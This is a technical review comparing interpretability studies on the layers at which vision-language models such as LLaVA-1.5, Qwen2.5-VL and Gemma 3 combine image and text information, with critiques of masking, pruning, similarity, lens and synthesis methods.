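Song and colleagues tested seven models, including LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, on six sets of questions about images, two of which (TextVQA and DocVQA) require reading. They set the hidden states of all image tokens to zero at one layer, recorded how far the model's accuracy fell, and repeated this at other layers.

Accuracy dropped most when the image was hidden at a few shallow layers. After about layers 18 to 20, hiding it made little difference, and Song and colleagues conclude that fusion is largely complete by then. In four of the models, accuracy dropped again at a much deeper layer, such as layer 29 of 32 in LLaVA-1.5. They call this a review layer and compare it to a person glancing back at a picture before answering.

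They also compared how each layer distributes its attention over the image tokens with how the last layer does. For two such distributions P and Q, they computed the Hellinger distance,

H(P, Q) = (1/√2) √( Σ (√p(j) − √q(j))² ),

which is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. The distance shrank with depth in general but rose again at layer 29 in LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-Next. In another check, they made Qwen2.5-VL answer from its intermediate layers. Its accuracy was close to zero before layer 18 and then rose.

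The masking results are hard to interpret because the paper does not make clear whether the zeros carry over to later layers. If they do, a large drop in accuracy at layer 3 shows only that the model still needs the image at layer 3 or later, which is only weak evidence of where fusion happens. The drop at the review layer, layer 29, would also be puzzling. Hiding the image at layer 25 would hide it from layer 29 as well and should do at least as much damage, yet accuracy holds up at layer 25. Lost information therefore can't explain the drop at layer 29. The zeros themselves might, since a vector of zeros never occurs in normal use and the zeroed tokens can still take up attention.

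If the original hidden states return at the next layer, the review layer makes sense, but the stable accuracy after layer 20 shows only that the model doesn't need the image at any single late layer. It could still use the image at many of them.

*From Patching to Pruning Visual Computation in Vision Language Models* (2026) replaces a layer's outputs with averages computed on other examples instead of with zeros. It does this separately for image tokens and text tokens. An average is closer than zero to what the later layers normally receive, so a drop in accuracy is more likely to reflect missing information.

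### Removing the image from a layer onward

Deleting all image tokens from one layer onward is easier to interpret, because it shows how many layers into the network the model still needs them. *When Token Pruning is Worse than Random* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines the information horizon as the layer after which all image tokens can be removed without loss, and finds that it lies deeper for questions about printed text.

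| Model | Layers | Horizon for general questions | Horizon for reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 32 | about 15 | about 24 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 28 | about 20 | about 27 |

The second row agrees with the token-dropping experiment by Shi and colleagues, in which the same model could hardly read after they removed the image tokens from its last eight layers. Both results indicate that the model finishes reading well after layers 18 to 20. They are consistent with Song and colleagues' results only if the masking in that study affected one layer at a time.

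Wu and colleagues also estimated how much each image token contributes. They removed all the other image tokens at layer i and noted the probability that the model gave to the first token of the correct answer. Then they removed the remaining image token too. The information in token k is the difference,

I(i, k) = p(correct, with only token k) − p(correct, with no image tokens).

In LLaVA-1.5-7B, this information varied a lot between tokens in the early layers. By layer 16, it was close to zero for all of them on general questions. Removing the least informative 75% of tokens at layer 10 improved the model's score on one test by 27.8%, but part of that gain came from using the correct answers to decide which tokens to remove. The estimate can also miss printed text that spans several tokens. If one token holds the "1" of "10/10" and the next holds the "0", each may provide little information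 without the other.

The number of layers for which a model needs the image also depends on what it has to write. In *Do Vision Language Models Need to Process Image Tokens?*, Ghosh, Babu and Agarwal (2026) removed the image tokens from different layers onward in LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL. Accuracy on one-token answers rose smoothly as the image tokens were kept for more layers, with no sign that a few layers were decisive. The models needed the image for more layers when writing captions. When the image tokens were removed early, asking for a chain of reasoning made the final answers less accurate than asking for the answer directly. Shalankin's two requests, one for a score and one for a step-by-step analysis first, might therefore give different horizons for the same photograph.

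These experiments hide the whole image, so none of them separates the printed words from the scene. With the street photographs, a researcher could remove only the image tokens under the white box, starting from each layer in turn, and find the earliest starting layer for which the rating still moves towards the printed number. The vision encoder spreads some of the text's influence to other image tokens, which would remain, so this layer would be a lower limit on how far into the model the text is still needed.

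### Comparing image tokens with the prompt

Another approach compares image tokens with text tokens inside a single run. Wei, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Study on Multi-modal Interaction in Vision Large Language Models*, averaged the cosine over every pair of one image token v and one text token w:

s(ℓ) = (1/mn) Σ Σ cos(v(i, ℓ), w(j, ℓ)),

where m and n are the numbers of image and text tokens. They used 600 images from each of two datasets, with the models InstructBLIP and LLaVA-1.5. Similarity rose slightly at first, then stayed well below the similarity within each group, climbed quickly in the middle-to-late layers and fell again at the end. Wei and colleagues interpret these stages as alignment, separate encoding, joint encoding and preparation of the output.

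*Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* instead compares the average image token with the average text token. In its 743-billion-parameter system, the cosine similarity between these averages reaches 0.46 by layer 12 and 0.91 at the last layer, though the two groups of tokens only partly overlap there.

A little algebra shows how both can be true. The paper scales every token's vector to length 1 before averaging. If V and W are the two averages, then

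average cosine over all pairs = V · W = |V| |W| cos(V, W).

Each group's average is shorter than 1 unless all the tokens in the group point the same way. If both averages had length 0.5 at the last layer (an invented figure), a cosine of 0.91 between them would correspond to an average cosine of only 0.23 between individual tokens. The two papers' numbers are therefore not on the same scale.

A shared component can raise either measure even when image and text tokens exchange no information, just as it can raise paired similarity. Neither paper subtracts such a component from these curves.

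The result also depends on how the image enters the model. *The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM* (2026) compared three designs. When image tokens entered with the text at the input, the image and text representations gradually converged and shared a space by the final layers. In the two designs that inject image features layer by layer, they stayed apart at every depth. Such a model can still use the image when similarity is low, because the injection never pushes the image features towards the text. Qwen3-VL combines the two approaches, with image tokens at the input and extra features in the next three layers, so it may not follow either pattern.

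Even perfect training would probably not make image and text representations identical. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* compared photographs with their captions, using separate vision and language models. One pair of photographs had a cosine similarity of 0.96, while their captions had 0.44. Across the dataset, image similarities differed from caption similarities about three times as much as similarities from two language models differed from each other. A caption leaves out much of what a photograph shows, so "aligned" can only mean that the representations agree on some things.

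### Translating image tokens into words

The logit lens is a popular method for reading hidden states. It multiplies a hidden state from any layer by the matrix the model uses at its last layer to score possible next words, then lists the highest-scoring words. Wei and colleagues applied it to image tokens in InstructBLIP. The words hardly matched the image captions in the early layers, and the match improved steadily from about layer 10.

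This method favours late layers because it assumes that every layer uses the last layer's format. *Fitting Vision Adapters* demonstrates the problem with a photograph of a dog on grass. According to the logit lens, "dog" begins to beat "grass" on the dog's own patches only in the middle layers. The researchers then used a Jacobian lens, which estimates how a small change to a hidden state would affect the final score for a word after passing through all the remaining layers. With u(w) as the output vector for word w, it computes

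v(w, ℓ) = average of ∂(u(w) · h(final)) / ∂h(ℓ)

over a set of images, and scores a hidden state by its dot product with v(w, ℓ). The dog's patches now read as "dog" from layer 12. In a stricter comparison of dogs with cats, on twelve images, the Jacobian lens distinguished them from the first layer, while the logit lens was unreliable until about layer 50.

Adding the "cat" direction to the image tokens of a dog also made the model score "cat" higher than "dog" in at least 22 of 24 tests, whereas adding it to the question's tokens did not. But the same procedure changed at most one of twelve answers in smaller systems built on Qwen3, although they too identified the animals correctly. The early readability seen in one very large model may therefore not extend to models with four billion parameters.

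Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LatentLens*, found early readability in a wider range of models by using a different comparison. They ran about three million image captions through each language model and stored each word's hidden states at several layers. For each image token, they then found the most similar stored states from any layer. GPT-5 judged whether any of the top five words fitted the picture.

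Across 15 multimodal models and all the layers examined, 68% of image tokens had a fitting word. The share was 24% with the logit lens and 32% with a comparison to the table of starting vectors. The test was fairly lenient, because a word also counted if it described something elsewhere in the image or was only loosely related. GPT-5's judgments agreed substantially with human ones.

Image tokens at the input most resembled text from the middle of the network, roughly layers 8 to 16. The vision encoder has already processed the picture before it reaches the input, whereas a typed word starts as an entry in a table and gains context over several layers. Comparing image and text at the same layer can therefore miss a match between different layers. *Fitting Vision Adapters* has similar evidence. An image token's cosine similarity with its closest entry in the word table averaged 0.059, about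 the same as for random vectors (0.057), even though other methods could read the tokens' content.

Much of the processing of printed words may also happen before the language model starts. *Reading Between the Layers* (2026) describes earlier research in which the first layers of an image encoder treated writing as visual texture, and only its last layers distinguished words by meaning. The earlier researchers suspected that even this late improvement mostly reflected spelling.

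### Building an image to match a word

Wybitul and colleagues used image synthesis in Gemma 3 4B to test for early alignment. If a grey image adjusted to match the vector for "Jupiter" at some layer then looks like Jupiter, the model must represent the word and the picture in a related way at that layer.

An optimiser can easily find meaningless noise that produces the right vector in one model. To discourage this, the researchers built each image as a sum of patterns at many resolutions, from 8 by 8 to 448 by 448 pixels. They also randomly shifted the image and added noise at every step. They then asked GPT-5, which had played no part in the optimisation, what the image showed.

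The tests covered over 100 concepts at seven layers. At layer 1, GPT-5 recognised about half of the animals and activities, 70% of the seasons and 30% of the celebrations. It recognised almost no famous people or nationalities at any layer. Recognition fell sharply at layers 15 and 20, where Gemma 3 shows its middle-layer anomaly.

These rates come from questions that named the category, such as "What season is in the image?" With four seasons, a guess would be right a quarter of the time, and there were only four season images per layer. Without the hint, GPT-5 reliably recognised only animals. The animal result is therefore the strongest evidence for alignment at layer 1, and it is good evidence because a guess without the hint is unlikely to name the right animal.

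In this test, a recognisable image shows that alignment exists, but failure to produce one may just mean that the optimiser got stuck. Even when the test succeeds, the image is artificial and might match a word much better than ordinary photographs do. Wybitul and colleagues also compared the words "apple" and "orange" with real photographs, which partly answers this objection.

They present their finding as a challenge to two earlier studies that placed alignment in the middle or late layers. Neo and colleagues used the logit lens, which can miss early alignment because it reads hidden states in the format of late layers. Venhoff and colleagues measured how well sparse autoencoders trained on text reconstructed the hidden states of images. This method can also miss early alignment because it measures overall fit without checking any particular concept.

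### Processing first, retrieving later

*Process-then-Retrieve*, an ICLR 2026 conference abstract, reports that early layers process the text and leave the image almost unchanged, and that only the final layers retrieve the relevant information from the image. Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026) argue for this view in detail in *Process then Retrieve*, drawing mainly on PaliGemma-3B, an 18-layer model.

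Image tokens in that model changed little from one layer to the next until about layer 11. The researchers then replaced the hidden states at layers 15 to 17 with those from layers 2 to 4 and measured the change in the model's next-word probabilities by KL divergence, which is 0 if nothing changes. The divergence was 0.20 when they replaced image tokens and 34.23 when they replaced text tokens.

The effect for image tokens may be small because the late image tokens are much the same as the early ones, as Shanbhag and colleagues argue. Or the model may no longer use the image tokens at layers 15 to 17, in which case replacing them with anything would make little difference. Putting the early image states into the middle layers had a larger effect (0.89), which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model uses the image only at the end.

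Results from other models support the first explanation. Ghosh and colleagues combined image tokens from an earlier layer with text tokens from a later one, for many pairs of layers, and the meaning of the captions barely changed. Removing the image harmed the captions, so the models must have been using the swapped-in tokens.

The evidence that attention to the image comes late is weaker. Shanbhag and colleagues report that the last token gave each image token an average weight of 0.0002 to 0.0009 in most layers, with a peak of 0.0013 at layer 16, while each text token got about 0.005. The image has 1,024 tokens, so an average of 0.0009 would give them 92% of all the attention, and an average of 0.0013 would give them more than 100%. The published figures therefore cannot all be plain averages over the image tokens. The total weight on each group of tokens would have been a better measure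 of how the model divides its attention between image and text.

High attention to part of an image doesn't reliably show that the model uses it. Song and colleagues marked the relevant region in 1,000 TextVQA examples and found that some irrelevant regions received high attention at every layer of LLaVA-1.5. When Shanbhag and colleagues switched off the 20 heads that attended most to the image, the share of captions judged accurate fell from 83% to 66%, but accuracy on questions stayed at 68%. With 5 or 10 heads off, question accuracy rose to 72%. These heads seem to matter for describing a picture, but the experiment found no evidence that the model needed them to answer the questions. Its samples were small, at 100 to 200 images.

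### Why early and late answers can both be right

Many of these results are compatible because they concern different steps. In a model with causal attention and the image first, an image token at layer 1 has received no information from the question. If it already resembles the word "dog", that is because training taught the encoder and projector to produce vectors that the language model can use.

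That transfer happens when the prompt's tokens attend to the image, which can take many layers. It can also happen before the answer depends on it. In Salazar and colleagues' experiments with Qwen3-VL-4B, the question's tokens contained information about the shape in a drawing, but the model normally answered using the shape information in the image tokens. A probe on the question's tokens would have detected that information well before it affected the output, or even if it never did.

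For a printed 8, the image tokens may therefore represent the number from the first layer, the number may be copied to the request's tokens in the middle of the network, and the rating may start to depend on that copy only in later layers. Each measure would then give a different layer, and all would be correct. Some disagreements remain, though. LLaVA-1.5-7B can still answer general questions when all its image tokens are removed halfway through the network, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that models ignore the image until the final layers.

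Most of the evidence concerns visual content in general, such as animals and objects. Only paired similarity compares images that differ solely in the overlaid text. The removal experiments also provide evidence about printed text, because they compare reading with other tasks. They suggest that vision and language finish combining later for words than the results for objects indicate. Some of the images produced in the synthesis experiment also contained legible writing, though the experiment was not designed to study text.

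| Measure | Question it answers | Result so far | Evidence on printed text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired similarity | Are the vectors with and without printed words nearly parallel? | By L1 or L2 in two Gemma models, never in three others | Direct |
| Zeroing image tokens at one layer | Where does hiding the image harm answers? | Mostly at a few shallow layers, with a late drop in four of seven models | Two of six test sets require reading |
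| Removing image tokens from a layer onward | How long does the model need the image? | Until about layers 15 to 20 for general questions, 24 to 27 for reading | Direct, but the scene disappears too |
| Cosine between image and prompt tokens | Do the two groups point in similar directions? | Increasingly with depth, sometimes with a fall at the end | None |
| Logit lens | Do image tokens already favour the right output words? | From the middle or late layers | None |
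| Jacobian lens | Would the remaining layers turn the image token into the right word? | From the first layers in one very large model, weakly in smaller ones | None |
| Nearest text states from any layer | Do image tokens resemble words in context? | From the input onward, for most tokens | None |
| Image synthesis | Can an image be built that matches a word's vector? | From layer 1 for some concepts | Incidental |
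| Moving early image states to later layers | Do later layers change the image in ways the answer needs? | Very little | None |
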